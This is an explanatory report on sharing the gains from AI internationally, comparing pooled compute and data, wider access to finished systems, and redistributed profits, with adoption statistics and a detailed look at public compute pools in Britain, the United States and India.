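# Sharing the gains from AI: pooling compute and data, widening access, or redistributing profits

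## What AI benefit sharing is and its three routes

AI benefit sharing is the deliberate effort to spread the economic and social gains of advanced artificial intelligence to people who would otherwise get little of them. These may be poorer citizens of countries with AI companies, or people in countries without any. Proposals differ mainly in whether they would share the computing power and data that go into AI, the finished systems, or the money the systems earn.

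In January 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to primary care in Africa. According to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), the programme aims to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That works out at $50,000 a clinic. The AI tools will help staff with patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals, and give them medical information in local languages, according to GeekWire, a technology news site.

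Suppose a donor could give that $50,000 per clinic in any form. The donor could pay for inputs, meaning computing power and data. Village clinics couldn't use these directly, so the recipients would be software developers, say at a university in Kigali, who would get access to a computing cluster and a collection of medical conversations in Kinyarwanda. They would use these to build a tool for the clinics, and the nurses would get nothing until it worked. Or the donor could give the clinics a ready-made assistant, free or at a price a Rwandan health budget can afford. A nurse could open it on a phone the same day, while the AI ran on a company's machines abroad. Or the donor could send money, which the clinics might spend on the assistant, a second nurse, or antibiotics. The question is pressing because the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American government's aid agency, about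 a year before Horizon 1000 began, as Adegoke (2026) pointed out in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*. Horizon 1000 is mostly a gift of finished systems, with some money and technical help.

### The definition and the chain

The division into three routes comes from *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to "support and accelerate international access" to AI's economic or wider social benefits. The word "efforts" excludes whatever the market would do anyway. If competition halves the price of a chatbot and a farmer in Malawi can then afford it, the farmer's gain doesn't count as benefit sharing. "Accelerate" includes schemes that only make a benefit arrive sooner than it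 otherwise would. Motive doesn't matter under this definition, so a government that finances sales of its own companies' AI abroad to win allies is sharing benefits, just as a charity is. "International" reflects the report's subject, and without that word the definition would apply equally well within a single country.

Dennis and colleagues attach each route to a stage of the AI value chain, the series of steps that leads from raw inputs to a product and then to earnings. The inputs are computing power, data, skilled engineers and knowledge of training methods. Companies turn these into AI systems, customers pay for the systems, and what remains after costs is profit. A scheme can step in at any of these points:

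- **Sharing resources** gives more people the inputs. Several states might pay for a common computing centre, much as they pool money for particle physics at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva. For data, one proposal is a trust that holds the data for its contributors, licenses it to AI developers and collects a percentage of the revenue.
- **Sharing access** gives more people the use of systems that already exist, for instance through public subsidies or lower prices in poorer countries.
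- **Sharing financial proceeds** passes on part of the money, whether as cash payments to households, grants from a global fund or dividends on shares in AI companies.

The stage also determines who benefits first. Shared inputs go to developers, and other citizens benefit later from what the developers build. Shared systems go to users, and money can go straight to the poorest households. All three routes depend on electricity, devices and internet connections, which Dennis and colleagues treat as supporting conditions. Many places lack this infrastructure, and about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access.

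### From chips to profits

Current AI models consist largely of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection in a network of simple calculating units. A program sets the weights during training by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the errors in the output and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors. The examples are called training data. Some of the largest known collections hold more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Dennis and colleagues equate to about 128 million books.

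All this arithmetic takes compute, meaning processing power and, by extension, the specialised chips that supply it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive phase of training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then adapts the general model to particular uses, which takes less compute but a great deal of human labour. The developers in Kigali would do this second kind of work, fine-tuning an existing model by training it a little further on their Kinyarwanda conversations.

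The costs continue after training. Each time a nurse asks the model a question, chips have to run the model to produce an answer, a process called inference. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute for each question. A donor who gives away a system therefore takes on running costs that grow with use.

A model alone is of little use to someone like a nurse. Developers turn it into a system by adding an interface, content filters and links to other software. For example, ChatGPT is a system that has used the model GPT-5. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so an unchanged model can lose that status as better ones appear.

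People use AI models in several ways. Most use an application such as ChatGPT, which is often free up to a limit and requires a subscription beyond it. A software firm can connect its own product to a model through an API (application programming interface). The firm usually pays by the amount of text that goes in and comes out, and the model stays on its owner's computers. A developer can also publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. The download is free, but users have to pay for the machines. The owner can cut off a user's access to an API, but nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

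A price that is small in a rich country can be a large share of income in a poorer one. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, or $240 a year. In the countries that the World Bank classes as low-income, average annual income was at most $1,145 a person, so a subscription would have cost at least a fifth of the average income. One way to address this is differential pricing, which means charging less for the same service where incomes are lower.

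Profit is revenue minus costs, so a company with enormous sales can still make none, and a promise to share profits then pays nothing. Dennis and colleagues cited press reports that some leading AI developers were operating at a loss. Equity is ownership of part of a company. A fund that holds 1% of the shares receives 1% of any dividends the company pays, and the holding can gain value long before the company makes a profit. By default, profits belong to the shareholders. Because a small part of the population owns most shares, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) warned in *The Windfall Clause* that automation could shift income from workers to owners unless somebody intervened.

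### Within one country and between countries

The term "benefit sharing" covers two different worries. One is that a worker in a rich country may lose a job to software while the software company's shareholders prosper. The other is that a country like Rwanda has no frontier AI company to tax. The reasons *Democratising AI* (2023) gives for spreading AI profits include easing the burden of job losses and keeping the gap between leading and lagging nations from widening.

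Many of the tools for sharing AI's benefits within a country already exist. A government can tax AI profits and spend the revenue on its own citizens. It can also buy compute for them. The United States has set up a National AI Research Resource for academic researchers, and Britain has been developing a similar facility. The European Union's investment in supercomputers, EuroHPC, falls between national and global sharing, since many states take part but most are fairly rich.

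Between countries there is no common treasury, and voters in Kigali have no say over corporate tax in Washington. Hence the interest in promises that companies make for themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues counted it a primary advantage of their proposal that it could pay out across borders, which most current taxes do not. The starting positions are also much further apart. In the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), an expert advisory body reported that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models. (The body called this a proxy, because most high-performance clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs.)

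The main proposals sort by scale as follows.

| What the scheme shares | Within one country | Between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | National computing centres for researchers | A common compute pool on the pattern of CERN; a UN-backed fund for compute and data |
| Systems | Subsidies for chosen users or uses; local applications built on open models, as in India's national AI programme | Prices that follow local incomes; export credit for foreign buyers; donor programmes such as Horizon 1000 |
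| Profits | Taxes on AI profits; a public fund that owns AI shares for citizens | Company pledges such as the Windfall Clause; larger foreign aid budgets; a multilateral fund that pays out dividends from AI shares |

The boundary between rich and poor countries is rough. Dennis and colleagues use the World Bank's category of low- and middle-income countries, those with a national income of $14,005 or less per person in 2023. That category included China, one of the two leading AI powers.

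A transfer between countries also doesn't determine who gains inside the country that receives it. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, say that AI's gains may be uneven within countries too. One study of Sub-Saharan Africa found that 47% of urban residents had internet access, compared with only 12% of rural residents. A free assistant offered to Rwanda could easily end up serving mainly people in Kigali.

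### Where the idea came from

The claim behind AI benefit sharing is older than AI. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) states that everyone has the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. According to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026), Latin American delegates championed the provision because they saw access to science as a condition of economic development.

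AI companies took up the theme in their founding statements. The first principle of the 2018 OpenAI Charter is "broadly distributed benefits". Under it, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence, or AGI (systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work), for the benefit of all. Google DeepMind describes its mission in similar terms. Such statements commit a company to very little unless they come with a mechanism for sharing the benefits. OpenAI at first had one, a cap on investors' returns, with everything above the cap going to a non-profit. By early 2025, the press was reporting that the company planned to abandon it.

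Researchers then worked out mechanisms for sharing these benefits. O'Keefe and colleagues started with profits. In a paper that first circulated in December 2019 and was formally published in 2020, they asked AI firms to promise humanity a large part of any future windfall, meaning profits that a firm could not earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. They wanted the promise in place before any firm had a serious prospect of such profits. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) started with AI systems. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, they outlined a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would bring advanced AI to underserved societies, and compared it to Gavi, the international vaccine alliance.

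The UN advisory body focused mainly on inputs. Its 2024 report recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", which would offer shared computing, data sets and models to developers in countries that could not otherwise obtain them. It also recommended model agreements for data trusts and a network of training centres. The fund's aim was modest because the body thought it unrealistic to promise the poorest countries compute that even the wealthiest struggle to acquire. The UN Secretary-General's follow-up report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), sorted countries into five tiers of AI maturity and argued that the right kind of finance depends on the tier.

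*Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2024 workshop paper, grouped these ideas under the headings of resources, access and money. The 2025 GovAI report kept the headings and added detail under them.

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set OpenAI the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", a form of access sharing. They also wrote that everyone should have the opportunity for a "meaningful share" in the prosperity AI creates, but did not say how people would receive it. A month later, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh made a stronger claim, that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology and that the mere opportunity to benefit is not enough. They do not give a detailed plan either. For advanced AI, they expect a mixture of open models, services free at the point of use, state provision and coordinated global action, and they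 consider the choice among these an empirical question.

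## Deciding the goal, the recipients and the obstacle

Before comparing chips, subscriptions and cash, a donor with $50,000 for a Rwandan clinic has to decide what the sharing is for, who has a claim to the gains and to which ones, and what now keeps those gains from reaching them. If the goal is to make Rwanda less dependent on foreign software, the money should probably go to developers in Kigali. If it is to keep more newborns alive this year, antibiotics may be a better use of the money than AI.

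### What the sharing is for

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing: inclusive economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of the states that host frontier AI companies.

The growth motive is based on how slowly poverty is falling. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and at the current pace 590 million still will in 2030. Dennis and colleagues also include help for workers whose jobs AI automates under this motive. Money has a clear advantage for this goal because the poorest people can spend it on whatever they lack. Access to a finished AI system can also help where it makes a nurse or a farmer more productive. Shared compute and data take the longest to produce benefits.

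Self-determination here means a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its people's values and without undue outside influence. An AI medical assistant that runs on a foreign company's machines does little to build that capacity, however well it works. Compute, data and training for engineers do more, because they leave the country with people who can build AI systems and judge those built elsewhere. The idea also applies to groups within a country. Dennis and colleagues mention Māori networks in New Zealand that want control over data about their own people and lands.

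Geopolitical motives are more mixed. A leading AI state may share to draw other countries into safety agreements, to make them less inclined to race, to strengthen common defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, or to win allies and customers. If it wants something in return, it has reason to prefer help it can adjust or withdraw, such as API access or cloud computing credits.

That preference conflicts with self-determination. A country that builds its health service around a foreign system and then loses access may be worse off than if it had never had the system. Conditions on access can do similar damage even if the donor never withdraws it, for instance if the recipient must use only the donor's cloud service. Dennis and colleagues cite the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty, in which restrictive intellectual property clauses made it hard for recipient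 countries to adapt the green technologies they received.

Growth and self-determination also compete, though to a lesser degree, because money the clinic spends on an engineer's salary can't be spent on nurses. Growth and geopolitics tend to favor different recipients, since the poorest country isn't necessarily the most useful ally. The geopolitical motive can also conflict with itself. In some models of AI competition, sharing technology can narrow the gap between the leader and the laggard, and so tempt the laggard into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Sharing money seems less likely to have that effect, unless the recipient spends it on chips.

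Most real schemes serve several motives at once, and a designer needs to know which one takes priority when they conflict. It can help to ask whether the donor would keep supplying the clinics if Rwanda's government bought a rival country's AI for everything else. If not, the scheme is mainly geopolitical, and the clinics should plan for it to end.

### Who has a claim, and to what

Whatever the donor's motives, the recipients may also have a claim to a share of the gains. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments that everyone has such a claim, and deny that inventors have any right to exclusive benefit. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the duty to share would fall partly on his own employer. The five arguments differ in whom they favour and in how well they support a claim to technology rather than money.

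**Human rights.** If people have rights to health, education and adequate food, and a technology is the only way or the best feasible way to secure them, then people have a claim to that technology against whoever can provide it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI may not yet be necessary in this sense for many standard uses. They also describe the argument as "capped", because it weakens as people's unmet basic needs shrink and no longer applies once those needs are met. The cap can rise over time, because the standard of health a person can reasonably demand depends partly on what the technology available at the time makes possible.

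The cap is useful to a designer because it puts the woman giving birth without a midwife ahead of the office worker with a slow chatbot, but it doesn't settle what form the help should take. The woman has a right to health care, so if a second nurse would protect that right better than an AI assistant, she has a claim to the nurse. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh lean towards technology because development aid comes with conditions and distortions, whereas mobile phones brought poorer countries income, information and emergency help without many of those difficulties. Their complaint is fair for aid between governments, but much weaker for cash paid directly to households, which need not carry any conditions.

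The strictest version of the argument from **beneficence** requires everyone, including AI developers, to bring about the best outcome they can. Many people find that too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also give a milder version, on which anyone who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to themselves ought to do it. The duty doesn't stop at the poverty line, because people above it can still gain. One objection is that frontier AI is very expensive to build. They reply that the cost is small relative to the possible gains, but acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too.

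The milder version fits shared access rather well. Once a company has paid to train a model, serving one more clinic costs little by comparison, though each answer still uses compute. Giving away a dollar in cash always costs the giver a dollar. But sharing access is better than giving cash only if the clinic gets more from the assistant than it would from the money spent running it.

**Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. No child chooses where to be born, and many people think it unfair for anyone to be worse off through no fault of their own. But unfairness alone may not give others a duty to act, and philosophers such as Robert Nozick have denied that it does.

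Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask why the claim should be to technology rather than money. Part of their answer is that technology shapes people's later opportunities, as electricity and the internet did. They also argue that large transfers of money between countries could help but aren't happening, so the responsibility passes to those who control the technology. That may be a good reason for a technology company to act, but it is a poor reason for someone who already has a budget to choose technology over cash, because that person can provide the money.

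AI developers build on centuries of mathematics and science, and on the present work of miners, teachers, infrastructure workers and taxpayers around the world. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that those who profit from this shared work owe something back. Nozick held that people who merely happen to benefit from a public good don't have to pay for it. The reply is that AI companies actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make commercial products from it. It is harder to say whether a fisherman on a remote island has contributed anything. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's practical answer is to include everyone, since nobody can trace the contributions person by person.

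A dividend seems a more natural way to repay a debt to contributors than a free subscription, so this argument supports sharing profits, or paying people for data, more naturally than the others do. It also allows larger contributors to receive more, and much of the money may then go to people who are already comfortable. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also suggest repaying the debt by investing in the education and health of the people who will sustain science in future.

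**Global economic justice.** People can't easily escape the rules of the world economy, and some of those rules work badly for the poor. For example, some trade rules protect industries in rich countries, and whoever holds power in a country is recognised as entitled to sell its natural resources. Those who benefit most from this system, including AI companies, have a special responsibility to help repair it. The most direct remedies are fairer rules and redistribution of wealth. Technology is another remedy, which matters most when governments won't use the others.

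Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that redistributed profits can satisfy these claims. A free assistant wouldn't satisfy them for a nurse who can't open it because she has no signal. How much each person should get remains undecided, which matters a great deal when the budget is small. The $50 million behind Horizon 1000 would come to less than one US cent per person on Earth. A scheme of that size has to choose its recipients, and the human rights argument gives the clearest order of priority. The universal arguments are more useful for designing a claim on very large AI profits.

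### Where the gains land

Without a scheme to share AI's gains, who receives them depends on competition and bargaining power. Suppose a translation agency charges $100 a document and pays its translator $80. With AI, the translator finishes two documents in the time one used to take, so the labour for each costs the agency only $40. If competitors have the same tool, they may drive the price down to $60, and the customer gets the whole $40 saving. If the agency has no serious competitors, it can hold the price at $100 and keep the saving as profit, unless the AI company raises its fee and takes some of it. If good translators are scarce, they may be able to bargain for higher pay. And if customers order no more documents than before, there is only enough work for half the translators, however the $40 is split.

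Users of new technology have historically gained the most from it. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. He counted only profits above a normal return on investment, so the figure excludes what ordinary owners of buildings and machines earned.

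Early evidence on AI suggests the same. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) had been worth about $97 billion to American users in the previous year, beyond what they paid. They asked users how much they would have to be paid to give up the tools for a month, and the average answer was $98. The main American developers took in roughly $7 billion from such products in the United States that year, and their profit could not have been more than that. This method can understate the benefits in poor countries, because people with very little money will usually accept a smaller sum to give something up. The same survey in Malawi would yield a low figure even if AI were changing lives there.

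If AI follows this pattern, a scheme that shares only the developers' excess profits will leave most of the value untouched, and whether people can use AI at all will matter more. But AI might not follow it. Most past inventions made workers more productive without replacing them across the board. Dennis and colleagues cite research which found that where US firms adopted more industrial robots, productivity rose but workers' share of income shrank. Other research they cite attributes more than half of the change in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2020 to automation. If AI can eventually do most jobs, the shift from workers to owners that O'Keefe and colleagues warned of could happen on a scale that we can't learn much about from Nordhaus's data.

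The software industry, where AI has changed the work most, shows no collapse in employment so far. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the number of software developers in the United States rose 8.5% in 2025 to about 2.2 million, and in March 2026 it was still about 4% higher than a year earlier. Microsoft attributes the growth to customers ordering more software as it becomes cheaper. These figures are only modestly reassuring, because Microsoft sells AI coding tools and a headcount doesn't measure pay.

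The gains are even harder to divide across borders. Many poorer countries compete by offering cheap labour. If a firm in Chicago replaces a call centre in Manila with software, the Philippines loses the wages, while the profits and lower prices may go to another country. Free access to a chatbot wouldn't make up for the call centre workers' loss, but money might, and so might new industries if they arrived in time.

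### Whether markets will do the job anyway

Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that a scheme to share the gains from AI may be unnecessary if users get most of them. Software spreads more easily than physical machinery, and the price of using a model of given ability has been falling. By early 2025, ChatGPT was available in all but a few countries, and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Few of these people need to train their own model. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* adds the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open-weight models have spread in Africa without any benefit-sharing treaty.

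Adoption figures allow a rough test. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each of 147 economies who used a generative AI product during a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts from anonymised data on activity on Microsoft's own products and then adjusts for people who use other devices. The measure correlates strongly with GDP. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that some countries get only a regional average, and that estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain.

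In the first half of 2025, 22.9% of working-age people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) used generative AI, against 13.1% in the Global South. By the second quarter of 2026, the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's release. The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, though it hardly changed in proportion because use grew by about a quarter in both regions. Markets are clearly spreading AI, but they aren't closing the gap. In mid-2026, the share of people using it in the South was still well below the North's share a year earlier.

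Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks use of the company's model Claude, showed a similar pattern in September 2025. Nigeria used Claude about a fifth as much as expected for its working-age population, India about a quarter as much, and Singapore more than four times as much.

Countries also don't need a frontier AI company to use AI heavily. In Microsoft's figures for early 2026, the United Arab Emirates had the highest rate of AI use at 70.1%, followed by Singapore at 63.4%. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranked 21st at 31.3%. These figures weaken the argument for a national model as a way to get citizens using AI, so the case for one has to rest on self-determination or on local needs that foreign products neglect.

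The averages also cover very different countries. South Africa was at 23.1% in early 2026, ranking 46th, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site. When Microsoft published its *AI Diffusion Report*, some of the least developed countries in Africa and Asia were below 10%, and the gap widened sharply where GDP per person fell below $20,000. The report also found that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI.

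Microsoft's figures for those basics come from international statistics that are a year or two older than its AI figures:

| Share of population | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Has access to electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Uses the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Has basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Used generative AI, early 2026 (ages 15–64) | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Dividing the last row by the second gives about 31 AI users for every 100 people online in the North, and 23 in the South. If the South's internet users took up AI at the North's rate, overall use there would rise from 15.4% to about 20%. That would close less than half of the gap. The remainder exists because fewer people are online, and no discount on a chatbot can reach them. (The calculation is crude. Microsoft uses internet access in making its AI estimates, so the method itself accounts for some of the link,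 and the age groups don't match.)

Regional averages understate the problem in the worst-connected places. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, compared with around 90% in Europe and the Americas, and that women in sub-Saharan Africa were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet. A scheme that doesn't account for these gaps could reach its target number of users and still miss most of the people it was meant for.

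Among people who are online, language seems to affect AI use. Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, had lower AI use than their income and internet access would predict. South Korea's experience suggests that better language support can help. Its share of users rose by 43% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft links part of the rise to the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Japan saw a similar rise, though new government policies took effect there at about the same time. Companies have a strong commercial reason to serve Korean and Japanese speakers, but probably a weaker one to serve speakers of Kinyarwanda. Use in Laos still grew by 31% over the same period, so poor language support evidently slows adoption without stopping it.

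The objection is therefore about right for a salaried, connected person who speaks a major language, since subsidizing that person's chatbot would mostly replace money that would have been spent anyway. It fails for people without a connection, and it is weak where the need is real but the customers are poor or few. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that markets have long underserved some parts of the world, so wider access to existing products may be less useful there than new applications that developers build with the people who will use them. The objection also doesn't address workers who can use AI freely but have lost their jobs to it.

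### Matching the obstacle to the route

A designer can now look for what is blocking the gain in a particular place. It makes sense to start with electricity and connections, because help with later steps is wasted without them. A place may face several obstacles at once. Dennis and colleagues note that compute is of limited value to a country without engineers who can use it, so a scheme may have to pay for both or neither.

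| What blocks the gain | A sign of it | What to share |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable power, connection or suitable device | People rarely use the internet for anything | Infrastructure first, or money to pay for it |
| Lack of skills | People are online but don't know what AI could do for them | Training, alongside access |
| Price | People use the free version up to its limit and stop | Access, through subsidies or lower prices |
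| Poor fit with local language or needs | People try the tool and give it up | Data, compute and training for local developers |
| Dependence on one foreign supplier | A public service would stop if the supplier left | Inputs, or open-weight models that run locally |
| Lost wages, with profits going elsewhere | AI is in wide use but displaced workers stay poor | Money |
| A need that AI doesn't meet | The clinic lacks drugs or staff | Money |
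| Nothing much | Use is already rising fast among the intended recipients | Nothing here; spend the budget elsewhere |

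## Building a shared pool of computing power

A compute pool is a stock of chips or cloud capacity that governments or donors pay for and share out among users by a rule. It suits places where people could build something useful if they had the hardware, as the developers in Kigali could. Researchers in rich countries are short of hardware too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip. Pools usually ration their time in GPU-hours, meaning the use of one chip for one hour.)

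### Purpose, ownership and location

Training, adapting and running models make different demands on hardware, so a designer should decide what the pool is for before buying anything. Training a model from scratch ties up thousands of closely connected chips, while adapting one may take only a handful for a few days, so many teams can take turns. Running a model for the public requires chips that are ready whenever a user asks a question, and some of them will sit idle at night. These uses are hard to combine on the same hardware. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Britain allots research computing, found that interactive work blocks chips even while it is idle, and that operators generally fix in advance how much hardware each kind of work gets.

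India's government covers the whole compute cost of training foundation models (large general models that others build on), but only 40% of the cost of running models and building applications, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. Favouring training makes sense if the goal is technological independence, but it seems the wrong priority for a clinic, because the application is the part a nurse can use. Where a decent open-weight model already exists, adapting it will usually produce more per GPU-hour than training a new one. A pool for a country like Rwanda should therefore probably be used mostly to adapt existing models, with some capacity reserved for running what its users build.

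The pool can own its chips or rent them. Ownership protects users from a foreign supplier that raises its prices or leaves, but an owned system takes a long time to set up. Britain confirmed funding for Isambard-AI, its largest public AI supercomputer, in late 2023, and the full system took its first real users in August 2025. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* presents this timeline as unusually fast. Cloud credits can start much sooner and don't leave the pool with old machines, but a donor can withdraw the credits. Dennis and colleagues distinguish raw access to hardware, which suits expert teams, from platforms with the tools already set up, which suit people who just want to build an application.

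India took a middle way by inviting private cloud companies to bid to supply chips at listed prices and subsidising the users. Bidders in the first round offered 18,693 GPUs at an average of 42% below market prices, according to a government answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament. Of these, 14,461 were already installed, so India got a pool without waiting for one to be built. But the companies still own the chips and have other customers. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) appeared in October, the same month as its *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), on Indian developers' struggle to secure chips, memory and power. A government that rents should reserve a fixed number of hours by contract, because listed prices do little for users when other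 customers are using the chips.

Users can reach a pool over the internet, so a pool for Rwanda need not be in Rwanda. Cheap, reliable power is a strong reason to put it elsewhere. At DiRAC, a British computing service for physicists and astronomers, electricity takes about £2 million of a £5.5 million annual operating budget, as Zachariadis and colleagues report. But large data sets are slow to move, a health ministry may refuse to let patient records leave the country, and whoever hosts the machine can switch it off. Local sites may also be better at finding and training new users, which is part of the reasoning behind a $100 million American programme for ten regional AI hubs, described in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). For a small country, guaranteed hours at a regional centre seem better value than a national machine room.

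### Who pays and who gets time

The British government pays for its computing pool, which is free to use. The American pool, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), is also free to users, but it combines public machines with contributions from more than 25 private partners, according to the National Science Foundation, which leads it. Corporate contributions provide more computing power than the public budget could alone, but some researchers don't want a technology company to see their proposals. Applicants who request only government-funded machines can therefore remain hidden from the private partners, according to slides from the NAIRR Pilot (2025).

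Indian users pay most of the cost of their computing time. The average winning bid was ₹115 per GPU-hour, and the government offered to cover up to 40% of it, according to a later answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025). With the full subsidy, users would pay ₹69, close to the average of ₹65 (well under a dollar) that the government now quotes. Charging discourages people from reserving chips they don't need, but it also keeps out a university team with no grant. Free computing time wouldn't cover that team's other costs. A British call for projects of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours offered no money, according to the notice from UKRI, the public research funder, so applicants had to fund their salaries elsewhere.

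Governments can also take shares in the companies whose compute they subsidise. India's government may acquire 1–2% of Sarvam, a start-up that trains Indian-language models, in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15–30 million.

Most public pools allot time by expert review. An applicant to the NAIRR Pilot writes a proposal of under three pages, at least two reviewers read it in a monthly round, and a committee with a member from every provider matches the successful projects to machines. Applicants get a decision within three months. Britain has separate application routes for different sizes of award, as set out in Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The entry route gives up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, equivalent to running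 four or five chips continuously. That would roughly double what a typical academic has. The largest awards reach 1.4 million GPU-hours, equivalent to running 160 chips for a year.

Allocation reviews take up a lot of experts' time. Operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that these reviews took about 60 to 100 person-hours, and some facilities sent award letters months after the call opened. The researchers conclude that this paperwork limits growth more than the hardware does. A sensible pool would give small requests a quick eligibility check and save full review for large ones.

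Once a user is approved, their jobs join a queue, and a program called a scheduler decides which job runs next. Its settings can greatly affect how long jobs wait. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated a busy system modelled on records from an American university cluster. When jobs ran in order of arrival, the average job took 4.1 times as long from submission to completion as it would have taken with no wait. A simple rule that accounted for job size cut this to 1.9 times, while the share of the machine in use fell only from 75.5% to 73.7%. The simulation used synthetic jobs, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a real pool.

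Users also have reasons to request more than they need. The scheduler kills a job that exceeds its requested time, so people pad their requests. Most facilities charge for what users reserve, whether or not they use it. DiRAC's time credits expire every quarter, and DiRAC reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%. A new pool could easily copy both rules.

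A shared pool also needs people to help its users. Early-career researchers and newcomers from fields such as medicine face the greatest barriers, according to Zachariadis and colleagues, because they have to manage several accounts and proposals and use software controlled by typed commands. Their survey had only ten respondents, mostly people who run or support such systems, though interviews with seven organisations suggested the same. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre that will run NAIRR's portal, training and user support, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says that none of the money is for hardware.

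### The pools that exist

Britain, the United States and India publish enough for a rough comparison.

| Pool | Size | Price to users | Demand and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge (April 2026) | Free | About 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users in Bristol's first year; every call oversubscribed |
| US National AI Research Resource | Equivalent to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips at launch in 2024 | Free | About 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years |
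| IndiaAI compute scheme | 38,231 chips from private providers (March 2026) | About ₹65 per GPU-hour on average | 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours approved by August 2026 |

The British chip counts come from a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the project numbers come from the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Cambridge has since opened a larger machine, Zenith. Cambridge University Hospitals describes it as a replacement for Dawn, the Intel system, though the University of Cambridge still lists both. Britain opened a call for cloud access in July 2026, according to the government's page on the *AI Research Resource* (2026).

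The American capacity figure is an old estimate by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. By spring 2025, the NAIRR Pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, and 80% of its partners' resources were in use.

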